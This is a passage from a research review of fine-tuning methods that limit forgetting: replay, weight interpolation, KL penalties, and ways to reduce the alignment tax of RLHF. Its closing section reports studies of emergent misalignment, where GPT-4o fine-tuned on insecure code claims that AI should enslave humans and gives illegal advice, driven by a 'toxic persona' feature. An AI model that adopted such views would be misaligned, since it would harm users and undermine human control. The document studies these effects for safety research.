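Replay fails when a model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens of English, then fine-tuned it on Spanish. It could improve its Spanish only by losing English, while a model trained on far fewer tokens per parameter could learn Spanish without that loss. This matters because some small commercial models are trained on tens of thousands of tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run.

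### Choosing how much to replay

A fixed replay fraction spends training steps on text that the model still predicts well, and may spend too few on text it is forgetting. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, let the model's own losses set the mixture. At each step they score a pool of candidate documents, half from the new domain and half from pretraining data:

score = current loss − reference loss

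The reference for new documents is a copy of the model already trained on that domain without replay, so the score measures how much the model still has to learn. For pretraining documents, the reference is the original model, so the score measures how much the model has forgotten. The highest-scoring half of the pool becomes the training batch.

Suppose a legal document has a loss of 2.4 now and 2.1 under the specialist copy, so it scores 0.3. A chemistry document's loss has risen from 1.6 to 2.0, so it scores 0.4, and a cooking document's loss has stayed at 1.9, so it scores 0. The chemistry document enters the batch first, then the legal one, and the cooking document is left out. Every pretraining document scores zero when training starts, so the new domain dominates the batch at first, and replay increases as the model forgets.

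Nemotron, a 12-billion-parameter model with public pretraining data, forgot less when adapted to legal text with Replay on Demand than with fixed 10% replay. At the same loss on legal text, its loss on general text rose by 0.071 with Replay on Demand and 0.125 with fixed replay. Its scores on multiple-choice tests fell by 4.9 points with Replay on Demand and 6.7 with fixed replay. On German text, Replay on Demand caused about as little forgetting as fixed 32% replay, and the model learned more German.

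Merging the original model with a copy fine-tuned without replay, a form of weight interpolation, led to better learning of the new domain but substantially more forgetting. Training on the whole mixture, with about twice as many tokens, led to slightly less forgetting but worse learning of the new domain.

The analysis by subject explains the gain. With fixed replay, a model still forgets the same subjects most as it does without replay. A fit across subjects gave a slope of 0.93 for 17% replay and 0.78 for 32%, where 1 would mean the pattern of forgetting had not changed. The slope was 0.39 for Replay on Demand, which settled at 24% replay.

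The comparison matched the number of training tokens, not the total compute. Thede and colleagues also had to train the specialist copy and score twice as many documents as they trained on. A developer would have to weigh this extra compute against the compute needed to try several fixed mixtures.

### Replay protects what it reaches

The linear network used to explain feature distortion shows the basic limit. Suppose the true function is x₁ + x₂ + x₃, the pretrained feature gives each coordinate a weight of 0.577, and the head starts at zero. The new task's only training input is (1, 0, 0). The correct answer is 1 for every input in the table.

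| Training data | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task only | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| New task and replay of (0, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

Replay repairs performance on the input it covers. It also helps the third input, but only slightly, by leaving the head closer to its correct value. Real abilities overlap more than these three inputs do, so replaying general text can protect skills that the text doesn't directly exercise. How far this protection extends depends on the replayed data.

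Thede and colleagues also tested a second model, Qwen. Its pretraining data are not public, so they replayed Nemotron's data instead. Their method still reduced the decline in general ability by 43% to 60% compared with no replay, but its advantage over fixed replay on the multiple-choice tests shrank. They attribute this to a weaker link between the loss on the borrowed text and Qwen's abilities. Fixed replay of the borrowed text also reduced forgetting, although it used the next-token loss that had backfired in the Verilog experiment. The two studies differ in model size, task and amount of replay, so they do not show when that loss is safe on borrowed data.

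The Verilog experiment also did little to test whether the chat model kept what it learned in chat training, such as how to follow instructions. Its samples looked like web pages and code files, not conversations, and multiple-choice tests can miss damage to written answers, as Joshi and colleagues found. Pretraining text helps a model keep what it learned in pretraining, so a developer who wants to keep behavior from a later stage, such as refusing dangerous requests, needs replay data from that stage. Kotha and Liang did this by replaying conversations instead of web pages for a model that had already learned to follow instructions.

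## Do these results hold beyond image-text models and natural image shifts?

Weight interpolation has also improved language models and robot controllers, and penalties that keep a model close to its pretrained version have prevented game-playing agents from losing skills. But the same methods have failed on tumor slides and in simulated kitchens, mostly where the pretrained model was a poor starting point for the task.

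### Wildlife cameras and tumor slides

The first studies of robust fine-tuning relied heavily on ImageNet and on large labelled datasets. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) tested the methods with far less data and on two other kinds of images. The iWildCam dataset contains automatic-camera photographs of 182 animal species, and its OOD test uses cameras absent from training. Camelyon contains small patches of tissue slides, labelled tumor or normal, and its OOD patches come from a hospital absent from training. The training sets ranged from about 1,000 images to the full datasets of 130,000 animal photographs and 302,000 tissue patches.

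Singh and colleagues compared each result with a reference network that was pretrained with MSN on ImageNet photographs, without labels, and then fine-tuned on the new data in the ordinary way. The table shows how many percentage points OOD accuracy changed from that reference after training on the full datasets.

| Method | Pretraining | ImageNet shifts | Wildlife photographs | Tumor slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
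| LP-FT | MSN | −0.6 | −0.2 | +7.5 |
| LP-FT | CLIP | +13.8 | −6.1 | +11.3 |
| Weight interpolation | MSN | −0.9 | −5.9 | +12.7 |
| Weight interpolation | CLIP | +16.4 | +4.8 | +14.2 |

The CLIP rows differ in pretraining as well as method, so part of each gain or loss comes from CLIP itself. MSN has no text network to provide a head, so Singh and colleagues averaged its linear-probing model with its LP-FT model.

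On wildlife photographs, LP-FT did not help with either starting model. Interpolation helped only with CLIP, but at every training set size, which supports the gain Wortsman and colleagues found on wildlife data. On tumor slides, LP-FT with CLIP improved OOD accuracy with all the training data but not with 15,000 patches.

The interpolation result for CLIP on tumor slides is misleading, because Singh and colleagues set α = 1 there, which means no averaging at all. They did so because the usual α = 0.5 did much worse:

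| Model, trained on all the tumor slides | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP (α = 0) | 50.5 | 51.6 |
| Average (α = 0.5) | 75.7 | 70.6 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP (α = 1) | 99.5 | 94.3 |

The pretrained model was close to guessing on this two-class task, and averaging with it lowered OOD accuracy by almost 24 points. The main weakness was CLIP's text-derived head, since a new classifier on the frozen features averaged 77.3% OOD with the smaller training sets. DINO, which was pretrained on ImageNet photographs without labels, averaged 84.3% in the same test, so CLIP's much larger pretraining set did not give it a better starting point here.

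On ImageNet, CLIP's pretrained head did much better than a new classifier trained on the same features with between 1 and 13 labelled images per class. The new classifier averaged 27.5% on the shifted sets, while zero-shot CLIP scored 57.4%.

### Language models that learn to follow instructions

Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested weight interpolation on three pretrained language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on Dolly, a collection of instructions with example answers, and averaged its weights with those of the pretrained model. They scored the models on MT-Bench, 80 open-ended questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

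| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.68 | 6.57 | 6.52 |
| Weight decay (a pull toward zero) | 5.84 | 6.81 | 6.59 |
| L2-SP (a pull toward the pretrained weights) | 5.78 | 6.68 | 6.65 |
| Weight decay, then averaging | 5.96 | 7.10 | 6.83 |
| L2-SP, then averaging | 5.85 | 6.84 | 6.89 |

Averaging improved the score in all six comparisons, by 0.07 to 0.29 points. Hao and colleagues call the problem it corrects overadaptation, in which fine-tuning goes so far that it hurts even the skill it is meant to teach. MT-Bench scores also fell quickly when they trained for more epochs. At similar MT-Bench scores, the averaged Llama models kept more of their ability on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and on a test of common sense.

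Part of the gain from averaging on MT-Bench may be better generalization to new kinds of instructions, rather than improvement on the fine-tuning domain itself. MT-Bench tests the same general skill as Dolly, but its questions come from a different source.

### Why averaging can help on the new task

Hao and colleagues explain the gain with a linear model, in which fine-tuning on limited, noisy data makes two kinds of error. A simplified case with one weight shows the idea. Suppose the pretrained weight lies a distance d from the right value for the new task. Fine-tuning lands on the right value on average, but noise in the data scatters it with variance s². The expected squared error of the averaged weight is then

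(1 − α)²d² + α²s²

The first term is the error from adapting too little, and the second is the error from fitting noise. The best α is d²/(d² + s²). With d = 2 and s = 1, the pretrained weight has an error of 4 and the fine-tuned weight has an error of 1, but averaging them with α = 0.8 gives an error of 0.8.

If the pretrained weight is far from the right value, averaging hardly helps, and the usual α of 0.5 greatly increases the error. With d = 10 and s = 1, the best α is 0.99, which lowers the error from 1 to 0.99, while α = 0.5 raises it to about 25. The tumor slides look like this case. Hao and colleagues' theorem does not cover it because the theorem assumes that the pretraining task and the new task share most of their structure.

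### Variety in mathematical reasoning

In Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, averaging preserves a different property, the variety of a model's attempts at a problem. A language model can often make several attempts and let a checker or a majority vote choose the final answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability ρ, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

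Pass@K = 1 − (1 − ρ)^K

Suppose a model has a 50% chance on each of two problems. Its average Pass@1 is 50% and its Pass@4 is 94%. Further training then raises its chance on the first problem to 100% but lowers it on the second to 10%. Pass@1 rises to 55%, while Pass@4 falls to 67%.

Dang and colleagues saw this pattern when they fine-tuned small models on reworded questions from GSM8K (grade-school math) and MATH (competition problems). Pass@1 kept rising, but Pass@K for larger K peaked much earlier. The models were settling on a single line of reasoning for each problem, whether or not it was right.

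To fix this, they averaged the final model equally with a copy saved after the first of ten passes through the data, which almost completely restored Pass@K and also raised Pass@1. On the MATH500 problems, the averaged model did 5% to 7% better than the final one when both could make several attempts. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes word choices more random, also added variety, but it lowered accuracy and never matched the averaged model's Pass@K. Reinforcement learning also progressed faster, with less data, when it started from the averaged model.

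These tests mostly used problems similar to the training data. To try less similar problems, Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter chat model on 114,000 math, science and coding examples and tested it on AIME24, the 2024 problems from a hard high-school math competition. The model lost less variety than in the earlier tests, but averaging again improved both Pass@1 and Pass@K.

Both models in each average had already had some fine-tuning, so the experiments do not show that averaging with the original pretrained model would work as well. An early checkpoint has probably already learned the expected answer format, which would make it closer to the other model in the average than the pretrained model is.

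### Robots

A robot policy is a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Generalist policies learn from tens of thousands of demonstrations that people record by steering robots, and developers often adapt these policies to a new task with 100 demonstrations or fewer. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (Yadav, Zhou et al., 2025) introduces RETAIN, a method that applies weight interpolation to generalist policies.

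Their real-world tests used a robot arm and a policy pretrained on other robot data and DROID, a collection of 76,000 demonstrations from 564 scenes. The new tasks were wiping a whiteboard, with about 50 demonstrations, and putting plates in a drying rack, with about 100, all from a single environment. The OOD tests changed the background, the objects and the camera angle. The team used one OOD scene to choose α from 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and two others for the final test.

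They compared RETAIN with ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA, freezing the policy's language model, and co-training, which replays pretraining demonstrations during fine-tuning. The other methods succeeded in 70% to 80% of trials in the familiar setting but only 30% to 50% in the new ones. In the new settings, RETAIN succeeded in more than 60% of trials with the plates and close to 80% with the whiteboard. Its success rate with the whiteboard was about the same in the familiar setting. On 44 other tasks, it did as well as the pretrained policy.

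Co-training almost always helped the policy keep its other skills, but did not always help with new variations of the new task. This fits the earlier finding that replay protects the abilities that the replayed data cover. Co-training followed by interpolation gave the best results on almost every test. When the robot learned the two tasks one after the other, RETAIN beat co-training on both.

In simulation, Yadav and colleagues also tested whether a lower learning rate could replace interpolation. It preserved more of the policy's other skills, as it does in language models, but reduced OOD success on the new task. They also found that interpolating only the language-model weights, while leaving the vision and movement parts fully fine-tuned, worked about as well as interpolating everything. They cannot fully explain why interpolation works on robots.

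### Agents that lose skills before they need them

Supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed dataset, but a reinforcement-learning agent collects its own data by acting, so its current behavior determines what it trains on. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) showed in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* that forgetting can therefore damage even the task the agent is learning.

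Suppose an agent can play the later levels of a game but not the first. By the time it learns to get past the first level, fine-tuning has overwritten its skill on the later ones. Wołczyk and colleagues recreated this problem with a robot that had to complete four tasks in order: hammering in a nail, pushing an object, pulling a bolt out of a wall, and pushing an object around a wall. The pretrained agent could do only the last two. Ordinary fine-tuning did no better than training from random weights. After 100,000 training steps, the agent's success at the final task had fallen to zero, even though the network still assigned high probability to some of the correct actions.

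The same problem can arise when the pretrained agent is competent from the start. In the dungeon game NetHack, the pretrained agent had learned to imitate a strong rule-based program. Because of small imitation errors, it rarely left the first dungeon level, so early training almost never included the deeper levels, and ordinary fine-tuning made the agent worse.

The most effective remedies were KL penalties that pull the agent toward its pretrained version. Kickstarting applies the penalty to situations the agent is currently visiting, while behavioral cloning applies it to stored situations from pretraining.

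| Environment | What the pretrained agent could do | Kickstarting | Behavioral cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetHack | play at a level of about 5,000 points | over 10,000 points, the best result | second best, also above the earlier record for neural networks |
| Montezuma's Revenge, a game of connected rooms | play from the seventh room onward | failed | best result |
| Four-step robot task | do the last two steps | failed | completed all four steps in 80% of attempts |

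Kickstarting failed in the last two environments because the pretrained agent had never learned the opening stages, and the penalty pushed the new agent to copy its useless behavior there. In NetHack, the pretrained agent played the opening well enough to be worth copying, but kickstarting still struggled to preserve the agent's skill at a puzzle deeper in the dungeon, because the agent rarely reached it early in training. Behavioral cloning kept training the agent on stored examples of the puzzle.

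A version of L2-SP that weights each parameter by its importance beat ordinary fine-tuning but did worse than the best KL penalty in every environment. Larger networks did not solve the forgetting problem, which got worse as the unfamiliar early part of the task grew.

### When staying close to the pretrained model helps

The successful cases shared three conditions, each of which can fail: pretraining had covered inputs like the shifted ones, the pretrained model's answers on those inputs were still right, and the starting weights were already close to a good solution for the new task.

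The clearest evidence about coverage comes from robot experiments. Yadav and colleagues repeated the plate task with policies pretrained on 20,000 demonstrations, on all of DROID, and on DROID plus the other robot data. The three performed about equally well in the familiar setting. In new settings, interpolation's gain over co-training grew with the amount of pretraining data, and the policy pretrained on the most data did nearly as well as in the familiar setting.

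Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *RARA*, found the opposite when the new task looked unlike the pretraining data. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with RETAIN in two simulated settings. Figures are average success rates in percent.

| Pretraining data | New tasks | Fine-tuning, ID | RETAIN, ID | Fine-tuning, OOD | RETAIN, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 demonstrations in a simulator | four tasks in the same simulator | 67.4 | 47.0 | 47.3 | 34.2 |
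| DROID, recorded on real robots | five tasks in simulated kitchens | 69.2 | 31.1 | 44.3 | 14.8 |

The second policy was pretrained on DROID, like the policy in Yadav and colleagues' successful tests, so a large and varied pretraining set was not enough for interpolation to work. Kang and colleagues attribute the failure to the gap between real and simulated scenes. Adapting to the kitchens takes a larger change in the weights, and points on the line between the old and new weights may no longer have low loss. In the first setting, interpolation may still have done worse than fine-tuning because the pretraining set was small.

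Kang and colleagues' own method can hurt when the pretrained behavior it preserves is wrong for the new task. It finds pretraining demonstrations similar to the new task, pulls the new task's features toward theirs, and penalizes changes to the features of the old demonstrations. Across 13 tasks, it raised average OOD success by 13.6 points over ordinary fine-tuning, but the benefit depended on choosing demonstrations of the same skill. On two pick-and-place tasks, pick-and-place demonstrations raised success by 18.8 and 4.9 points, while bell-pressing demonstrations lowered it by 6.7 and 20.0. On a task that requires pressing an alarm clock, the bell-pressing demonstrations raised success by 10.3 points. With randomly chosen demonstrations, OOD success in the first simulator was 34.9%, against 47.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

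InstructGPT had a similar problem when replaying web text during fine-tuning brought back some misconceptions. Image benchmarks rarely expose this kind of failure, because a sketch of a lemon has the same correct label as a photo of one.

The pretrained model's distance from a good solution matters most for interpolation, as the tumor slides showed. In Yadav and colleagues' simulated tasks, success fell almost to zero when the averaged policy was too close to the pretrained one, which had not learned the new task. A developer can check for this risk by testing the pretrained model on the new task before choosing α. A model that starts close to a good solution still needs protection, though. The NetHack agent began as a close imitation of a strong player and got worse under ordinary fine-tuning.

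## How much ability does alignment training erase, and what reduces the loss?

Alignment training usually weakens some of a language model's other abilities. On standard tests, the loss ranges from under one point to more than ten, depending on the model, the method and the ability. Averaging the weights from before and after training reduces the loss, and training a model on its own outputs often causes a smaller loss than training it on answers from other sources. Most of this evidence concerns the abilities a model keeps, not whether the behavior it learns carries over to new situations.

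### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Much alignment training builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train InstructGPT. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) divides RLHF into three stages: supervised fine-tuning on good sample replies, training a reward model on people's choices between pairs of replies, and reinforcement learning that raises the predicted reward while a KL penalty keeps the model close to the one from the first stage.

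If two replies have rewards r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers reply 1 is e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). For example, rewards of 2 and 1 give a 73% chance.

Two simpler variants are common. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, the model writes several replies to each prompt and then trains on the one with the highest reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the compared pairs themselves. For a preferred reply y₊ and a rejected reply y₋, it minimizes

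−log σ( β [ log(π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋)) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before DPO, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the preferred reply by a larger factor than that of the rejected one.

The alignment tax that Ouyang and colleagues saw in InstructGPT is a form of forgetting, so the remedies from earlier sections may apply.

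### Rising reward, falling translation scores

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured the alignment tax on OpenLLaMA-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model with public pretraining data. They first fine-tuned it on conversations, then ran ten rounds of rejection sampling with a reward for helpful and harmless replies. In each round, the model wrote 32 replies to each of 2,048 prompts and trained on the best ones. They counted only the ability lost during these rounds as alignment tax.

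The tests covered multiple-choice questions (ARC, RACE and PIQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and French-to-English translation. As the reward rose, reading and translation scores kept falling. Multiple-choice scores rose at first and fell later, so a developer who checked only multiple-choice scores early in training would have missed the losses in reading and translation.

Lin and colleagues then compared stopping after fewer rounds, penalizing the size of the weight change, LoRA, a moving average of the weights, distillation from the model before RLHF, and interpolation between the weights from before and after RLHF. Every method reduced the loss of ability but also gave up some reward, so they are best compared by how much ability each kept at a given reward. By that standard, interpolation beat nearly all the others.

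In separate runs with PPO, a stronger KL penalty also reduced forgetting, but by less than interpolation did at the same reward. Weakening the penalty below 0.05 made training collapse, and the model suddenly refused to answer questions or left sentences unfinished.

Replay had worked well for InstructGPT, and the public pretraining data let Lin and colleagues test it too. They mixed in up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. Replay beat interpolation on reading comprehension but lost on multiple-choice questions and translation. They suggest that the replayed text covered too few of the model's abilities. Even the largest amount, 1.6 billion tokens, is about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion in pretraining. (They give the share as 0.03% in one place and 0.01% in another, but their token counts imply 0.13%.)

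### A separate ratio for each group of layers

Weight interpolation normally uses one ratio α for the whole network. Lin and colleagues split OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into an input, a middle and an output group and interpolated one group at a time. Interpolating only the input group improved both the reward and the other abilities.

The explanation extends the earlier theory of spurious cues, in which averaging helps because two models rely on different cues. In the extended theory, averaging helps more when two tasks are similar, and not at all when they have no possible answers in common. Early layers handle things like word meaning, which both chatting and translating need, so averaging should help most there. The theory covers a one-layer classifier, so it only suggests why averaging early layers might help most in a language model.

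Heterogeneous model averaging gives each group its own ratio but fixes the mean of the ratios. With a mean of 0.4, for example, the groups might get 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The method picks the ratios that make the merged model assign the highest probability to about 2,000 high-reward replies from the RLHF model. It needs no data on the abilities it is meant to protect. Using six or nine groups instead of three gave slightly worse trade-offs, probably because the extra ratios overfitted to the reward.

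They also applied it to two public 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr-7B-β (built on Mistral-7B and aligned with DPO) and Zephyr-7B-Gemma. GPT-4 judged the chat replies.

| Model | Chat win rate (%) | Reading (F1) | Multiple choice (%) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| Zephyr-7B-β, merged by layer group | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
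| Zephyr-7B-Gemma, merged by layer group | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score improved, though most only slightly. The merged models used a mean ratio of 0.2, so by the paper's formula they kept only a fifth of the change from alignment training.

### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

The choice of training method also affects how much a model forgets. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, using math, chemistry questions and tool use. The supervised runs trained on correct answers, which for math and chemistry came from stronger models. The reinforcement learning runs used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best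 trade-offs between learning the new task and forgetting.

As the new skill improved, scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning. In math, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in those scores. The gap between the two methods was similar for a robot model that learned to pick up a can and was tested on opening and closing drawers.

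*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) independently found the same pattern in models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the gain on the new task and the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is a small improvement.

| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
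|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

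Supervised fine-tuning produced larger gains in instruction following and, with Qwen, slightly larger gains in general knowledge. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following.

### Why a model's own samples favor nearby solutions

Shenfeld and colleagues illustrate the cause with a task with many right answers. The model sees a handwritten digit and must name a digit of the same parity, so any even digit is correct for a picture of a 4. Suppose the starting model gives the probabilities in the second column below.

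| Answer | Starting model | Trained on its own correct answers | Trained on the label "0" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 3.3% | 100% |
| 2 | 10% | 16.7% | 0% |
| 4 | 30% | 50.0% | 0% |
| 6 | 10% | 16.7% | 0% |
| 8 | 8% | 13.3% | 0% |
| any odd digit | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Both trained models always answer correctly. Training the model on its own samples spreads the 40% probability it gave to odd answers over the even ones in their original proportions, so the KL divergence from the trained model to the starting one is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51. If a supervisor instead labels every even digit "0", the model learns to put all its probability on an answer it originally gave 2% of the time, and the divergence is ln(1/0.02), or 3.91.

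The result holds generally. If p is the starting distribution, S the set of correct answers and q any distribution over S, then

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p restricted to S) + ln(1/p(S))

The last term is the same for every q, so the divergence is smallest when q keeps the model's own correct answers in their original proportions. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the perfect solution with the smallest divergence, under idealized conditions that real neural networks don't meet exactly.

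### Does distance predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on pictures of digits and clothing, fine-tuned it on digits alone, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Forgetting closely tracked the KL divergence from the starting model to the tuned one, measured on the new task's inputs. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while changes in weights or internal activations explained 34% to 58%. Across the language models, divergence explained 71%.

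They also trained the network with supervised learning on the labels that give perfect accuracy at the smallest divergence. It forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, which suggests that the advantage comes from the final model, not the algorithm used to reach it. They do not know why diverging more on the new task should damage old abilities.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker correlation of 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on correct answers sampled from the starting model once, before training. In theory, these answers come from the perfect solution closest to the starting model, yet the fine-tuned model still forgot heavily. For example, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on general knowledge, compared with 28.9 when the answers came from a stronger model. The model likely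 overfitted to the five or fewer answers sampled per question instead of reproducing the full range. Drawing fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented the forgetting.

Rejection sampling fine-tuning also draws fresh replies every round, but Lin and colleagues measured a marked loss of pretrained ability. The type of reward may explain the difference. A right-or-wrong reward stops changing the model once every answer is correct. Picking the best of 32 replies always favors some replies over others, so the model keeps changing. If it fitted each round perfectly, its divergence from the starting model would reach about 2.5 after one round and 34 after ten. The low forgetting in the two studies of right-or-wrong rewards therefore may not carry over to RLHF, where a learned reward can keep rising.

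### Larger models and longer training pipelines

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence on larger models in *CapTrack*. They further trained seven chat models with 4 to 80 billion parameters on mixtures of general data and legal or medical data, and measured the change on 28 benchmarks. Under matched training conditions, supervised fine-tuning lowered scores by 12.7% on average and DPO by 2.7%. Larger models did not consistently forget less. The loss also did not always show on ordinary benchmarks. After training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained slightly on knowledge and instruction following but lost 16.4% on multilingual tests.

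DPO trains on fixed preference pairs, not the model's own samples, so sampling cannot explain its low forgetting. The frozen reference model in its loss may help limit forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SimPO, a similar method without a reference model, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

On models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, Thede and colleagues also tried LoRA and merging the tuned weights with the original ones. Both reduced forgetting only by giving up some of the gain in legal skill. This agrees with most of the results from Lin and colleagues, where interpolation offered the best trade-off but rarely reduced forgetting without losing some of the gain from tuning.

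Other evidence on model size is mixed. Shenfeld and colleagues saw the same trade-off under supervised fine-tuning at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, while *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites a study in which forgetting increased with model size from 1 to 7 billion parameters.

Large commercial models now go through several rounds of reinforcement learning, and each can erode the last. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that RLHF partly traded off against instruction following. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a final stage to recover lost skills, called on-policy distillation. The model writes a reply, and an earlier checkpoint that was good at that kind of task acts as a teacher. Each token earns a reward of

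log(teacher's probability / model's probability)

If the teacher gives a token 60% and the model gives it 30%, the reward is +0.69, and at 10% and 40% it is −1.39. The method trains the model on its own samples while pulling it toward a reference model. It uses several references, each for the skill that reference had learned best.

### Choosing the preference data

Developers can also reduce the tax by training on fewer, better-chosen examples. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, ran DPO on a public dataset of preferences for harmless replies. They measured ability as the average score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, code and math, and alignment as the share of held-out pairs in which the model gave the preferred reply a higher probability than the rejected one.

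| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B: ability lost | Llama-3.1-8B: alignment gained | Qwen2.5-7B: ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5.42 | 8.67 | 1.49 |
| Random 5% | 1.08 | 7.00 | 0.70 |
| Selected 5% | 0.93 | 10.82 | 0.13 |

For Llama, training on a random 5% of the data avoided most of the loss in ability, so much of the benefit came from training on less data. Selecting which data to use mainly improved what the model learned. The selection method drops pairs if the two replies differ greatly in length, the starting model already strongly favors one reply, or the wording resembles the general-ability data. Training Llama on the fifth of the data where the starting model's preferences were strongest lowered its ability by 3.48 points, compared with 0.08 for the fifth where they were weakest.

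### Kept abilities and learned behavior

The alignment scores in these studies mostly come from the same source as the training data. Kim and colleagues tested on held-out pairs from their training dataset, and Lin and colleagues measured the reward that OpenLLaMA was trained to increase. Even so, the scores can be hard to interpret. Llama initially favored the preferred harmless reply in only 45% of pairs, and in 56% after the best training, but the comparison adds up log-probabilities over the whole reply, which tends to penalize longer replies whatever their content.

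The Zephyr results are closer to a test of generalization, because the chat questions were not part of alignment training. But they measure general helpfulness, not whether a model follows a rule in situations its developers did not foresee.

Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets among their tests of retained ability, to check, for example, whether a model still handles harmful requests properly after learning arithmetic. Thede and colleagues found that DPO on legal data made models refuse unsafe requests less often, by 1.1% for Qwen models and 7.1% for Llama models. Both results concern whether an old behavior survives new training. Testing whether a new behavior generalizes would require training it in one kind of situation and measuring it in another, as the image studies did with photographs and sketches. For instance, a model that learned to refuse dangerous requests in conversation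 could keep every ability in these benchmarks and still comply with the same requests while working through a task with software tools.

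## Can these methods stop narrow fine-tuning from causing broad misbehavior?

Fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one narrow field can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Several defenses applied during training, including a KL penalty and a small amount of well-chosen safe data, cut this effect by more than 90% on standard test questions. Each defense has drawbacks, and some of the misbehavior can return when a prompt resembles the harmful training data.

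### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an effect they first reported in 2025 and call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans or offering illegal advice. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

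Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause broad misbehavior, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent implied by the training replies matters more than their content.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They attribute it to the personas, or characters, that a model learns to imitate from its pretraining text. Strengthening a malicious character reduces the loss on a dataset of bad medical advice, but that character also gives bad advice about everything else. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening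 this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

As in the dominoes test, more than one rule fits the training data. The model could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or to be malicious in general.

### Why the reference is now the aligned model

Staying close to the pretrained model made sense for CLIP, but a pretrained language model is where the malicious characters come from. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for text that activates the features behind emergent misalignment. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

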